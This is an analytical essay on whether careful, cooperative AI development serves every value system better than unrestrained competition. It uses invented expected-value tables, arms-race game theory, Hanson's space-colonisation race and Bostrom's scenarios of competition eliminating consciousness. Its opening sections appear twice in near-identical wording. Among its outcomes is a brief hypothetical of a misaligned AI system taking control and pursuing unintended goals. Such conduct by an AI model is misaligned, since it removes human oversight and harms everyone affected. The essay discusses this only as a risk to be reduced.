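# Is careful, cooperative AI development better for every value system than unchecked economic competition?

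## What does the claim say, and what does it compare?

Companies and states could race to build advanced artificial intelligence, each afraid of coming second, or they could agree to slow down, test what they build and share influence over the result. Some writers on the long-term future claim that careful, cooperative development gives every value system better prospects than unchecked competition does. A *value system* here is any consistent way of ranking possible futures as better or worse, such as a moral theory, a religious ideal or one person's private aims.

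Brian Tomasik, an essayist whose priority is reducing suffering, made an early version of the argument in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013; last revised 2015). He argues that a team in an AI arms race is under pressure to build something that can win, which may be much worse than what the team would ideally want and makes no allowance for what the other teams want. If the race slackens, the teams have time to add safeguards and to bargain over what the AI should do. Tomasik concludes that a slower and more deliberative world is "one in which all values have better prospects for being realized". He thinks it would also help reduce suffering, because developers in a hurry are less likely to guard against computations that suffer.

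According to this argument, the race can hurt even the team that wins it, so the front-runner and those who expect to lose both have something to gain from cooperating.

The argument works only if society improves during the extra time. Tomasik imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they reached the verge of general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but far less than they did over the centuries that followed. He also gives a counterargument, that conditions are pretty good now and a long wait might bring something worse, such as another cold war. The question is therefore whether a society gains more wisdom for each step in technology when it develops more slowly. He leaves the answer open for economic growth in general.

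Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) supplies the background premise for why the arrival of AI should matter to every value system. The agents most able to achieve their goals are the most likely to shape the future, and AI may come to exceed humans in that ability. An agent with almost any goal also has a reason to keep it, because changing it would make the original goal less likely to be achieved. The goals of a superintelligent system could therefore outlast those of any leader or constitution, perhaps by millions of years, while the effects of other good works fade as societies change or collapse.

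Gloor rightly hedges this with "plausibly". Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, thought that reliable goal preservation would be very tricky in such complex systems. If he is right, less is at stake, because goals would later drift away from a good settlement as surely as from a bad one. The comparison between racing and restraint could still have the same result.

The boldest wording also comes from Gloor (2018), who wrote in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* that careful, cooperative development without arms races seems "exceptionally positive from all perspectives". The remark is striking because most of the essay is about where perspectives disagree. For instance, he argues that preventing human extinction from causes other than AI is an unpromising project for people who mainly want to prevent suffering. But he makes the remark about cooperative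 development almost in passing, and gives little argument for the word "all".

### Care, cooperation and the alternative

*Careful development* means building AI with enough time, testing and safeguards that it does what its makers intend and they understand its effects. An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues the goals its designers meant it to pursue, and misaligned otherwise. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* divides the alignment problem into a technical part, how to make AI act on an intended set of values, and a normative part, which values those should be. Careful development helps with the technical part. *Cooperative development* means that rival companies, states and moral camps agree to limit races and share influence over the result, which affects whose values the AI is given.

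The claim is about care and cooperation together. AI development can have either without the other, so evidence that one is good does not show that the other is. A single company with no serious rival could spend twenty years testing everything and build a system that does exactly what its board wants, for ever. That would be careful but not cooperative, and the testing would not help anyone who dislikes the board's plans. A consortium could give every major state a seat and a fair share of the proceeds, but release its system untested because the members all trust one another. If the system is misaligned, none of the members will get their share.

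The alternative is the *competitive baseline*, the future that results if market and strategic competition shape AI and nothing deliberately restrains them. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, distinguishes competition that somebody set up for a purpose from competition that emerges from uncoordinated actions and serves no purpose. The baseline includes only the second kind. Firms competing for customers within rules that a society chose are an example of the first.

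Competition between actors might push the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, which Assadi calls an *evolutionary future*. A future qualifies if the dominant actors, had they been able to decide beforehand, would have steered somewhere persistently and significantly different. The term is not defined as a criticism, and such a future might even be worth choosing. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied does not count, because Assadi treats any path within those actors' bargaining range as chosen.

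A future that no camp ranks first could still be one that each camp prefers to a rival's victory. So even if nobody would have chosen an outcome, it doesn't necessarily leave everybody worse off. Whether competition is bad for every value system depends on what it produces and on what would have happened instead.

Competition could also stop without cooperation. Assadi lists three possibilities: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a defensive advantage so great that a community can ignore its competitors. A world government could come about through conquest rather than cooperation. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, adds that ending large-scale Darwinian competition would probably not end suffering.

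### The comparison in numbers

Let *o* stand for an outcome and *U*ᵥ(*o*) for the score that value system *v* gives it. Let *P*_C(*o*) be the probability of that outcome under careful cooperation and *P*_B(*o*) its probability under the competitive baseline. The claim is that for every value system *v*:

Σ *P*_C(*o*) · *U*ᵥ(*o*) > Σ *P*_B(*o*) · *U*ᵥ(*o*)

Each side of the inequality is an average of the scores, weighted by how likely the outcomes are. "Better *in expectation*" means that this average, taken before anyone knows the outcome, is higher. In economics, a *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The inequality is slightly more demanding, because every party has to gain.

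The claim is also undemanding because it compares each value system's score for careful, cooperative development only with that same system's score for unchecked competition, so nobody has to decide how much happiness is worth a unit of religious devotion. Multiplying all of one system's scores by ten would not change the verdict.

This example uses four outcomes. In a *negotiated future*, the different camps strike a bargain. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives a simple case in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians spread joy to distant galaxies. Under *misaligned AI*, a system takes control and pursues goals nobody intended. A *competition-shaped future* is Assadi's evolutionary future. Under *rule by a few*, a small group uses AI to entrench itself so that later generations cannot remove it, which is called *lock-in*.

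The three value systems are a flourishing view, whose goal is as many happy lives as possible; a *suffering-focused view*, which puts preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness or more lives; and the view of a religious community that wants to keep its way of life and expects to have no place under narrow rulers. Every number below is invented.

| | Negotiated future | Misaligned AI | Competition-shaped future | Rule by a few | Expected value, baseline | Expected value, careful cooperation |
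|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, baseline | 10% | 30% | 45% | 15% | | |
| Probability, careful cooperation | 50% | 10% | 15% | 25% | | |
| Flourishing view | 80 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 27.5 | 54.5 |
| Suffering-focused view | 70 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 32.5 | 49.5 |
| Religious community | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 24 | 36 |

For the flourishing view, the baseline has an expected score of 0.10 × 80 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.45 × 30 + 0.15 × 40, or 27.5. With the probabilities for careful cooperation, the expected score is 54.5. Careful cooperation scores higher than the baseline on all three views, even though it makes rule by a few more likely. I assumed that increase because institutions strong enough to restrain rivals might also be abused.

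## What does the claim say, and what does it compare?

Some writers on the long-term future claim that careful, cooperative development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) gives every value system better prospects than unchecked competition does. A *value system* here is any consistent way of ranking possible futures as better or worse, such as a moral theory, a religious ideal or one person's private aims. Under unchecked competition, companies and states would race to build advanced AI, each afraid of coming second. Under careful, cooperative development, they would agree to slow down, test what they build and share influence over the result.

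Brian Tomasik, an essayist whose priority is reducing suffering, made an early version of the argument in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013, last revised 2015). He argues that a team in an AI arms race is under pressure to build something that can win. The winning AI may be much worse than what the team would ideally want, and it makes no allowance for what the other teams want. If the race slows, the teams have time to add safeguards and bargain over what the AI should do. Tomasik concludes that a slower and more deliberative world is "one in which all values have better prospects for being realized". He thinks it would also help his own cause, because developers in a hurry are less likely to guard against computations that suffer.

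According to this argument, the race can hurt even the team that wins it, so both the front-runner and those who expect to lose have a reason to cooperate.

The argument holds only if a slower pace makes society gain more wisdom with each advance in technology. Tomasik imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they came to the verge of general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but far less than they actually did over the following centuries. He also notes that conditions are pretty good now, and a long wait might bring something worse, such as another cold war. He leaves open whether slower economic growth in general would help.

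Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) supplies the background premise for why AI should matter to every value system. The agents best able to achieve their goals are the most likely to shape the future, and AI may come to exceed humans in that ability. Almost any goal also gives an agent a reason to keep that goal, because an agent whose goal changed would no longer pursue the old one. A superintelligent system's goals could therefore outlast those of any leader or constitution, perhaps by millions of years, while the effects of other good works fade as societies change or collapse.

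Gloor is right to hedge this with "plausibly". Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, thought that reliable goal preservation would be very tricky in such complex systems. If so, less is at stake, because later drift would erode a good settlement as surely as a bad one. The comparison between racing and restraint could still have the same result.

Gloor also gives the boldest wording of the claim, writing in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018) that careful, cooperative development without arms races seems "exceptionally positive from all perspectives". The remark stands out because most of the essay is about where perspectives differ. For instance, he argues that preventing human extinction from causes other than AI is an unpromising project for people who mainly want to prevent suffering. He makes the remark almost in passing and gives little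 argument that it holds for all perspectives.

### Care, cooperation and the alternative

*Careful development* means building AI with enough time, testing and safeguards that its makers understand its effects and it is *aligned*, meaning that it pursues the goals they intended. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad divide the alignment problem into a technical part, how to make AI act on an intended set of values, and a normative part, which values those should be. Careful development helps with the technical part. *Cooperative development* means that rival companies, states and moral camps agree to limit races and share influence over the result, which affects whose values the AI is given.

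Care and cooperation can easily occur separately. A single company with no serious rival could take twenty years, test everything, and build a system that does exactly what its board wants, forever. That would be careful but not cooperative, and anyone who dislikes the board's plans would gain little from the testing. A consortium that gives every major state a seat and a fair share of the proceeds could release its system untested because the members all trust one another. If the system were misaligned, none of them would receive their share. The claim is about care and cooperation together, and evidence that care is good does not show that cooperation is.

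The alternative, the *competitive baseline*, is the future that results if market and strategic competition shape AI and nobody deliberately restrains them. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, distinguishes competition that somebody set up for a purpose from competition that emerges from uncoordinated actions and serves no coherent purpose. The baseline excludes the first kind, such as firms competing for customers within rules a society chose.

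Unplanned competition might lead to what Assadi calls an *evolutionary future*, in which competition between actors has pushed the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He does not mean the term as a criticism, and such a future might even be worth choosing. A future counts as evolutionary if the dominant actors, had they been able to decide beforehand, would have steered somewhere persistently and significantly different. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied does not qualify, because Assadi counts any path within those actors' bargaining range as chosen.

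A future that nobody would have chosen isn't necessarily worse for everybody, because each camp might still prefer it to its rivals' victory.

Competition could also end without cooperation. Assadi lists three things that could stop it: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a defensive advantage so great that a community can ignore its competitors. A world government could come about by conquest rather than cooperation. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, adds that ending large-scale Darwinian competition would probably not end suffering.

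### The comparison in numbers

Let V(o) be the score that a value system v gives to an outcome o. Let C(o) be the probability of that outcome under careful cooperation, and B(o) its probability under the competitive baseline. The claim is that for every value system v:

Σ C(o) × V(o) > Σ B(o) × V(o)

Each side of the inequality is an average of the scores, weighted by how likely the outcomes are. "Better *in expectation*" means better as judged by these probabilities, before anyone knows the outcome. Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The inequality is slightly more demanding because every party has to gain.

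In another respect, the claim is undemanding. It compares each value system's score for careful, cooperative development with that same system's score for unchecked competition, so nobody has to decide how much happiness is worth a unit of religious devotion. Multiplying all of one system's scores by ten would not change the result.

Four outcomes are enough for an example. In a *negotiated future*, different camps strike a bargain. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives a simple case in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians spread joy to distant galaxies. Under *misaligned AI*, a system takes control and pursues goals that nobody intended. A *competition-shaped future* is Assadi's evolutionary future. Under *rule by a few*, a small group uses AI to entrench itself so that later generations cannot remove it, which is one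 form of *lock-in*.

The three value systems are a flourishing view, whose goal is as many happy lives as possible; a suffering-focused view, under which preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness or more lives; and that of a religious community that wants to keep its way of life and expects to have no place under narrow rulers. Every number below is invented.

| | Negotiated future | Misaligned AI | Competition-shaped future | Rule by a few | Expected value, baseline | Expected value, careful cooperation |
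|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, baseline | 10% | 30% | 45% | 15% | | |
| Probability, careful cooperation | 50% | 10% | 15% | 25% | | |
| Flourishing view | 80 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 27.5 | 54.5 |
| Suffering-focused view | 70 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 32.5 | 49.5 |
| Religious community | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 24 | 36 |

For the flourishing view, the baseline is worth 0.10 × 80 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.45 × 30 + 0.15 × 40, or 27.5. With the other row of probabilities the same scores come to 54.5. All three views gain, even though rule by a few becomes *more* likely under careful cooperation. (Institutions strong enough to restrain rivals might also be strong enough to abuse.)

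The example also works for value systems that only rank outcomes and give no scores to average. The flourishing view ranks the negotiated future first, then rule by a few, then the competition-shaped future, with misaligned AI last. Careful cooperation raises the chance of this view's best outcome from 10% to 50%, of one of its best two from 25% to 75%, and of anything better than misaligned AI from 70% to 90%. Because the chance rises at every step, careful cooperation has the higher average under any scores that respect this order. The same is true for the other two views in the table, each with its own ranking.

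A different ranking of the outcomes can reverse the result. Suppose someone with a suffering-focused view expects misaligned AI to leave only unfeeling machinery, and scores that outcome 90. They expect a negotiated future to contain some suffering, and score it 50. The baseline then comes to 45.5 and careful cooperation to 44.5. The 90 is open to doubt because the machinery an AI uses to colonise space might include minds that suffer, a possibility raised in Gloor's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Reasoning about the benefits of cooperation will not settle that question, because it depends on what AI would build.

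### Which value systems count as "every"?

Taken literally, "every value system" includes every conceivable one, which makes the claim false. A sadist who wants as much suffering as possible loses from anything that reduces suffering. No policy could be better for every conceivable value system, because any system that ranks the policy above the alternative has an opposite that reverses the ranking.

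A *power maximiser*, an agent that wants growth and resources for their own sake, is a less contrived case. If it is good at competing, restraint leaves it with less of both. Tomasik describes a milder case, an agent for whom value rises with the square of the matter it controls. An even chance of getting all the matter M is worth M²/2 to this agent, and a guaranteed half is worth only M²/4, so it would rather fight than share. He thinks such agents are rare.

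It is easy to refute the claim this way, but Tomasik probably never meant "all values" so strictly. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he grants that more wisdom could hurt a Stone Age tribe that wants nature left alone, and that wider education could hurt people who want to reduce suffering if it increased support for disaster shelters.

A much weaker claim is that *most* value systems gain. Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn take roughly this approach in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describing policy aims as directions of change from a variety of normative starting points. Sotala and Gloor, writing about suffering on an astronomical scale, call its prevention the common interest of "many different value systems". Claims about many or most value systems are easier to defend, but they lose the appeal of the original, because a majority can gain at the expense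 of a minority, which then has no reason to go along.

That leaves the claim that every value system *with many human adherents* gains, which is the version worth testing. A single widely held view that loses would refute it, and if it holds, nearly everyone has a reason to back the same policy. "Many" is vague, and counting adherents is an odd way to decide who matters, since animals and any future digital minds have none of their own. The claim also allows unequal gains. Tomasik says that bargains follow power, so those with more power get more of what they want. If a small sect's prospects went from 2 to 3 while a superpower's went from 40 to 70, the claim would hold for both.

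### Gains in expectation, and attempts that fail

A compromise can improve every side's expected outcome and still leave one side worse off than if they had fought. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them, with equal chances of controlling the first general AI. The winner of a fight gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, so fighting is worth 50 to each. A compromise that removes the suffering the ecologists care least about keeping might be worth 60 to each, so both should accept it. Yet the side that would have won gives up 40 points, and a side that put its chances above 60% would expect to do better by fighting unless the deal gave it more. The case for compromise is therefore weakest for a front-runner who feels sure of winning.

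The probabilities C(o) also describe successful cooperation, and people can only choose to attempt that. Tomasik notes that trades between value systems depend on robust mechanisms for making and keeping deals, which are much harder to come by in the "wild west" of AI development. He also worries that if only some parties slow down, the cautious ones will lose the race.

Suppose a small group takes over the institutions meant for cooperation, so that the chance of a negotiated future drops to 20% and the chance of rule by a few rises to 55%, while the other two outcomes stay as likely as before. The expected value is then 42.5 under the flourishing view and 37.5 under the suffering-focused view, both still above the baseline. For the religious community it is 18, compared with 24 if nobody had attempted cooperation. If the attempt has probability s of succeeding, the community gains from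 it only when 36s + 18(1 − s) > 24, which means s must be above one third. At lower odds the attempt is no longer a Pareto improvement, even though success would be.

Replacing the invented numbers requires four estimates. The first is where competition leads, because almost any alternative looks good compared with a grim outcome, but not compared with a tolerable one. The second is how much more time and testing would reduce the chance of misaligned AI, and whether each value system wants it reduced. The third is how much cooperation would raise the chance of a bargain, and what that bargain would offer the weaker parties. The fourth is what the attempt risks. Knutsson (2025) points out in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that measures against one danger, such as extinction or vast suffering, may increase another. An agreement that half the parties break could have this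 effect.

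## How can competition produce a future that nobody chose?

Competitors can end up with an outcome they all dislike, even if each chooses sensibly at every step. A *negative-sum dynamic* is a contest that leaves all participants worse off than they would have been under an alternative open to them. The standard example is an arms race.

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to keep a small arsenal or build a large one. The scores below are invented, and each cell lists State A's score first.

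| | B keeps a small arsenal | B builds a large arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps a small arsenal | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| A builds a large arsenal | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B keeps a small arsenal, A gets 8 by doing the same and 10 by building, because a larger arsenal lets A dictate terms. If B builds, A gets 1 by holding back and 4 by building. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 4 each, when they could have had 8 each by keeping small arsenals.

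Both states understand the situation, so showing them the table would change nothing. Both would sign a treaty if each could be sure that the other would comply, so they need a way to make credible promises.

It also helps if the contest repeats. Suppose the states face this choice every year, and each will keep a small arsenal until the other cheats, then build every year afterwards. Cheating gains 2 points in the first year and loses 4 in every later year. If p is the chance that the contest continues from one year to the next, the expected number of later years is p/(1 − p), so cheating doesn't pay when 4p/(1 − p) > 2, or when p is above one third. But this works only if each state can see what the other is building, and if one year's lead isn't enough to win for good, because a state that had already won wouldn't face the later losses.

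### Two problems under one name

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is the popular statement of the idea. He borrows the name Moloch from an Allen Ginsberg poem for whatever keeps a system going when everyone inside it hates it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, counts fourteen scenarios in the essay, including fishermen who won't pay for filters that would benefit them all. In the harshest scenarios, one competitor gains an advantage by giving up something valuable, and rivals have to give it up too or drop out. The competitors end up in about the same relative positions as before, but without the thing they gave up.

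The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticises the essay for merging two problems. One is the negative-sum dynamic, in which everybody would welcome a way out. The other is that competition may favour some values over others, so people with the losing values decline while the winners are content.

Alexander's fable about rats on an island could illustrate two problems. At first the rats have plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. As the island fills up, a sect that gives up art to look for food leaves more descendants, and eventually no rat makes art. If the surviving rats all miss art, they could agree to have fewer young and take it up again. But if they descend from rats that never cared for art, none of them wants that agreement. Coordination solves only the first problem, and a power maximiser gains nothing from it.

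### The race through space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out how a race to colonise space might affect the colonists. In his model, small craft called seeds land at "oases", such as stars, and grow into colonies, which then launch more seeds. The first seed to reach an empty oasis gets it. Hanson assumes nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases. Enforcement seems especially hard when the seeds travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

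Colonists choose how long to grow before launching seeds, how far and fast the seeds fly, and how well they withstand collisions. Let G be the average number of a colony's seeds that survive to found a new colony. If seeds travel a distance x and the time from one landing to the next is T, the frontier moves at speed x/T.

Suppose that G is 3 at the frontier. A colony there could launch earlier, with fewer seeds, and still more than replace itself. Its descendants would get slightly further ahead with each generation, until they made up the whole frontier. The same reasoning applies whenever G is above 1, so the frontier is stable only when colonists have traded all their spare growth for speed and G is exactly 1. Such a colony might use its resources to launch a million seeds, of which on average one survives.

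Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary, or can change, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to favor some values over others. The colonists at the frontier are then the ones who care most about staying there, and they don't regret burning resources to do so. The losers are those who wanted to use the resources for something else, perhaps including the people who launched the first seeds. Some races through space might instead be like an arms race, in which all the colonists would rather keep the resources but burn them for fear of falling behind. A treaty would then help everyone.

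The colonists don't use up everything, either. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that takes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. They use whatever supports rapid growth and hurry on, and those who fall behind try to catch up rather than build lasting civilisations. Hanson wrote the paper partly to explain how colonists could have passed through our part of the universe and left so much starlight and matter unused. Those with patient values might find plenty left over, unless slower colonists followed the first wave. Hanson also considers a second wave from the same origin. At 79% of the speed of the first, it would have covered about half the volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49.

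The strength of the selection depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists settle over short distances and so go through many generations. If they travelled much further at each step, there would be few generations, and competition might lead to different strategies. In a mailing-list exchange about the paper, Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but said someone would have to work out a model.

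Hanson (2003) wrote that nobody can take charge of evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) makes a weaker claim, that the behaviour of our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. The later claim seems easier to defend because it allows partial coordination to have some effect.

### Has this happened before?

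Assadi compares an evolutionary future to the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies had more people and tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone was a farmer.

Early farmers had worse nutrition and more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called the switch to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody decided on it. People with Stone Age technology had no way to coordinate across the world. If they could have, most would probably have kept their old way of life.

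Assadi presents competition as a plausible reading of the evidence on farming, and evidence this old can hardly support a stronger claim. Even if he is right, the example doesn't show that every value system lost. The first hundred generations of farmers would have had good reason to regret the change, but farming eventually supported cities, modern medicine and a population in the billions. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible might be glad of it.

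People today seem to have more choice. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks probably makes them less competitive. Constitutions and religions also last for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. But Assadi gives two reasons why modern experience may hide how strongly competition shapes the long run.

The first is that average income is far above subsistence, so people can afford unprofitable practices. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only a limited amount of wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and a growing population could then use up the surplus. If total output levelled off at twenty times what the population needed to survive, and the population then grew by 1% a year, the surplus would be gone in about 300 years. Whether this happens depends on birth rates, which have fallen below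 replacement in many rich countries. The argument holds only if groups that keep having many children make up a growing share of the population.

His second reason is that technology now changes too quickly for selection to take full effect. An institution that gives an advantage at one level of technology can't spread everywhere if that level lasts only a few decades. If technological change slowed or stopped, competition would have time to eliminate whatever gave no advantage. The argument is therefore stronger for the distant future than for the next few decades. If AI speeds up technological change, selection among human institutions may weaken further for a while, unless digital minds that can copy and modify themselves make selection faster too.

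### Three things that could stop it

Of Assadi's three conditions for avoiding an evolutionary future, a world government is the most obvious. It would hold a monopoly on legitimate force, so it could ban a practice that gives its users an economic or military edge but has bad effects in the long run. National elites might gradually hand power to global institutions, or one country might conquer the rest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. A similar acceleration might take a country with 15% today to 95%. The government would also have to last. One that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have covered only a small part of the time for which the Earth can still support life. (It might also be a tyranny, which is a separate worry.)

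Coordination doesn't always need a government. Assadi takes an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, were worried about overfishing, so they limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. Each fisher drew lots for a starting spot and then moved one along every day, so that everyone had a turn at each. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. States have also coordinated on a larger scale to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

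The fishers of Alanya could see one another's boats, but rival states often can't see what the other side has. Even good information doesn't guarantee a deal. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid the fighting. But once the first country has its 60%, it is stronger and may demand more. The second country can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal.

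Technology might help with such commitment problems. Countries could put large sums in escrow and lose them if they broke a treaty, or they could jointly build machines to enforce it. Technology can also help cheats, as a 2015 programming competition on nuclear disarmament showed. Contestants had to write inspection software that looked honest but secretly favoured the country under inspection. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, which would let a country get credit for dismantling weapons while keeping the real ones. Assadi concludes that it is too early to be very confident that future technology will favour openness over deception.

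A strong defensive advantage may have existed before. The sea protected some hunter-gatherers, possibly including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, from competition until farmers had ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so that no rival can cross between them. But a community that planned to rely on this would have to keep up with its competitors until then.

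### How likely is an evolutionary future?

Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If each probability on the right is 50%, the bound is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. To get the bound below 1%, someone who is equally confident in all three conditions must be at least about 79% confident in each, since (1 − 0.79)³ is just under 0.01. Someone who is more than 99% sure of one condition also gets a bound below 1%, whatever they think of the other two.

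Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would be a mistake, because the second and third depend on what has already failed. The rivalries that prevented a world government might also hinder treaties. If the three figures were 50%, 70% and 80%, the bound would rise to 28%. But if conquest failed because defence was so strong, the third probability should be low.

The bound also depends on the assumption that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are absent. Assadi argues that it is difficult to see how else such a future could be prevented, which is a reason to think it likely, but not certain. Competition might be too weak to override what people want, or it might favour something that many of them would have chosen. If an evolutionary future were only 60% likely without the three conditions, the bound would fall from 12.5% to 7.5%.

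The estimate rises because meeting a condition makes it possible to avoid an evolutionary future but doesn't guarantee it. A world government, for example, might not foresee where competition was leading, or might do nothing about it. Assadi then lowers the estimate to account for the chance that humans go extinct, or that uncontrolled AI takes over, before any of this can happen. If that chance is 20%, a bound of 12.5% falls to 10%.

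I don't think any of these percentages deserves much trust, but the calculation is useful because it shows how much someone has to believe to dismiss the possibility. It doesn't estimate how bad an evolutionary future would be, which Assadi leaves for future work.

### How realistic is unrestrained competition?

No actual market is as unrestrained as the competitive baseline. Courts enforce contracts, the law stops firms from destroying their rivals' property, and customs discourage a lot of behaviour that is legal and profitable. Rivalry between states is closer to the baseline, though states also sign treaties and sometimes comply with them.

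In Zvi's summary, Alexander accepts that four things hold competition back today, namely spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers or voters, and coordination. Alexander expects technology to gradually remove the first three, leaving only coordination. Zvi thinks that people who despair over this are treating competition as if it were perfect, so that anyone who can sacrifice something to become stronger must do so. Real competition is imperfect. For example, kingdoms don't reliably expand until they break.

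*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* adds that norms and traditions break many of these traps, and that people need only be 95% selfish rather than 100%. That may be true when the temptation to cheat is small, but 5% concern for others wouldn't be enough in the arms race above. Suppose each state counts its rival's score at 5% of the value of its own. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 8 + 0.4, or 8.4, while building is worth 10 + 0.05, or 10.05. A state would prefer to hold back only if it gave its rival's score a weight of more than two sevenths, about 29%, and few states care that much about their rivals.

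So unrestrained competition is best understood as an extreme case, and comparing careful cooperation only with that case makes cooperation look better than it should. If the realistic alternative were an equal mix of the two sets of invented probabilities in the earlier example, all three views would still gain from careful cooperation, but only half as much. The flourishing view's gain, for example, would fall from 27 points to 13.5.

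The realistic alternative might not be a mixture, though. Suppose that competition regulated by reasonably good laws gives a 45% chance of a negotiated future, 15% of misaligned AI, 35% of a competition-shaped future and only 5% of rule by a few. For the religious community, this is worth 0.45 × 60 + 0.35 × 40, or 41, compared with 36 under careful cooperation. The community prefers regulated competition because it is less likely to lead to rule by a few. The flourishing view still prefers careful cooperation, by 54.5 to 48.5, and so does the suffering-focused view, by 49.5 to 46. With these numbers, careful cooperation is better than unrestrained competition for all three value systems, but better than regulated competition for only two.

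## Would competition eliminate what people value?

Even mild competition can change a population a great deal if it continues for long enough. Suppose two lineages of colonists start with equal resources. One reinvests everything it earns and grows at 10% a year. The other spends 1% of its income on music, so it grows at 9.9%. If growth compounds continuously, the ratio of the first lineage's resources to the second's after t years is

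e^(0.100t) ÷ e^(0.099t) = e^(0.001t)

After 1,000 years the ratio is about 2.7, and the music lovers have 27% of the total. After 10,000 years the ratio is about 22,000, and they have less than a twenty-thousandth of the total.

The music lovers have far more than they started with, and they may not care that the other lineage has even more. They suffer a loss only if the other lineage can take what they own or gets to new resources before they do. Secure property rights, or weapons that made defence much easier than attack, would protect their existing holdings, but neither would give them a fair share of anything new. The ratio between the two lineages' holdings would stop changing if there were nothing left to claim and each side kept what it had. If that happened after 500 years, the music lovers would keep about 38% permanently.

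Growth at 10% a year can't last for 10,000 years. A lineage that started from a single atom would use up the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe in about 1,840 years, and by then the ratio would be about 6. The ratio would reach 22,000 only if resources kept changing hands after growth ended, for instance because the lineages kept fighting over the same territory and one won slightly more often.

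### Minds without experience

Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers whether competition could eliminate conscious experience, which is more basic than music. He imagines that people can make *uploads*, software copies of human minds, and that engineers learn to separate an upload's abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload could then stop maintaining its own arithmetic module and rent a better one when it had accounts to do. It might do the same for language, and eventually for decisions about its personal life. Some uploads would prefer to do these things themselves, as some people knit their own cardigans, but they would be less efficient, and competitors would gradually displace them.

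Competition might produce a society of vast, intelligent structures that build and trade without feeling anything. Bostrom compares such structures to corporations, which most people value only for what they do for human beings. He has no objection to machines replacing biological humans if the machines are conscious, but he fears a rich society with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth.

The scenario depends on whether engineers could split minds into modules without making them less efficient. A language module might work well only with the mathematics module that developed alongside it, in which case the best unit might still be about as large as a human mind. Bostrom sees no compelling reason to be confident that it would be, because human minds may be the best design only under the limits of human neurology. His argument is a fair reason for doubt, but it isn't evidence that modules would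 outcompete whole minds. It is also unclear whether the modules, or the structures built from them, would be conscious.

In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers are conscious but never stop working. Humour, friendship and sport were useful to our ancestors but might be useless to an upload. The most successful workers might spend all their time improving the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

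Such workers wouldn't necessarily be unhappy. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns readers not to judge by how they themselves would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families again. Competition would favour whatever feelings made workers most productive, which might include deep absorption in the task or constant fear of replacement.

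### Hasn't competition left room for these things so far?

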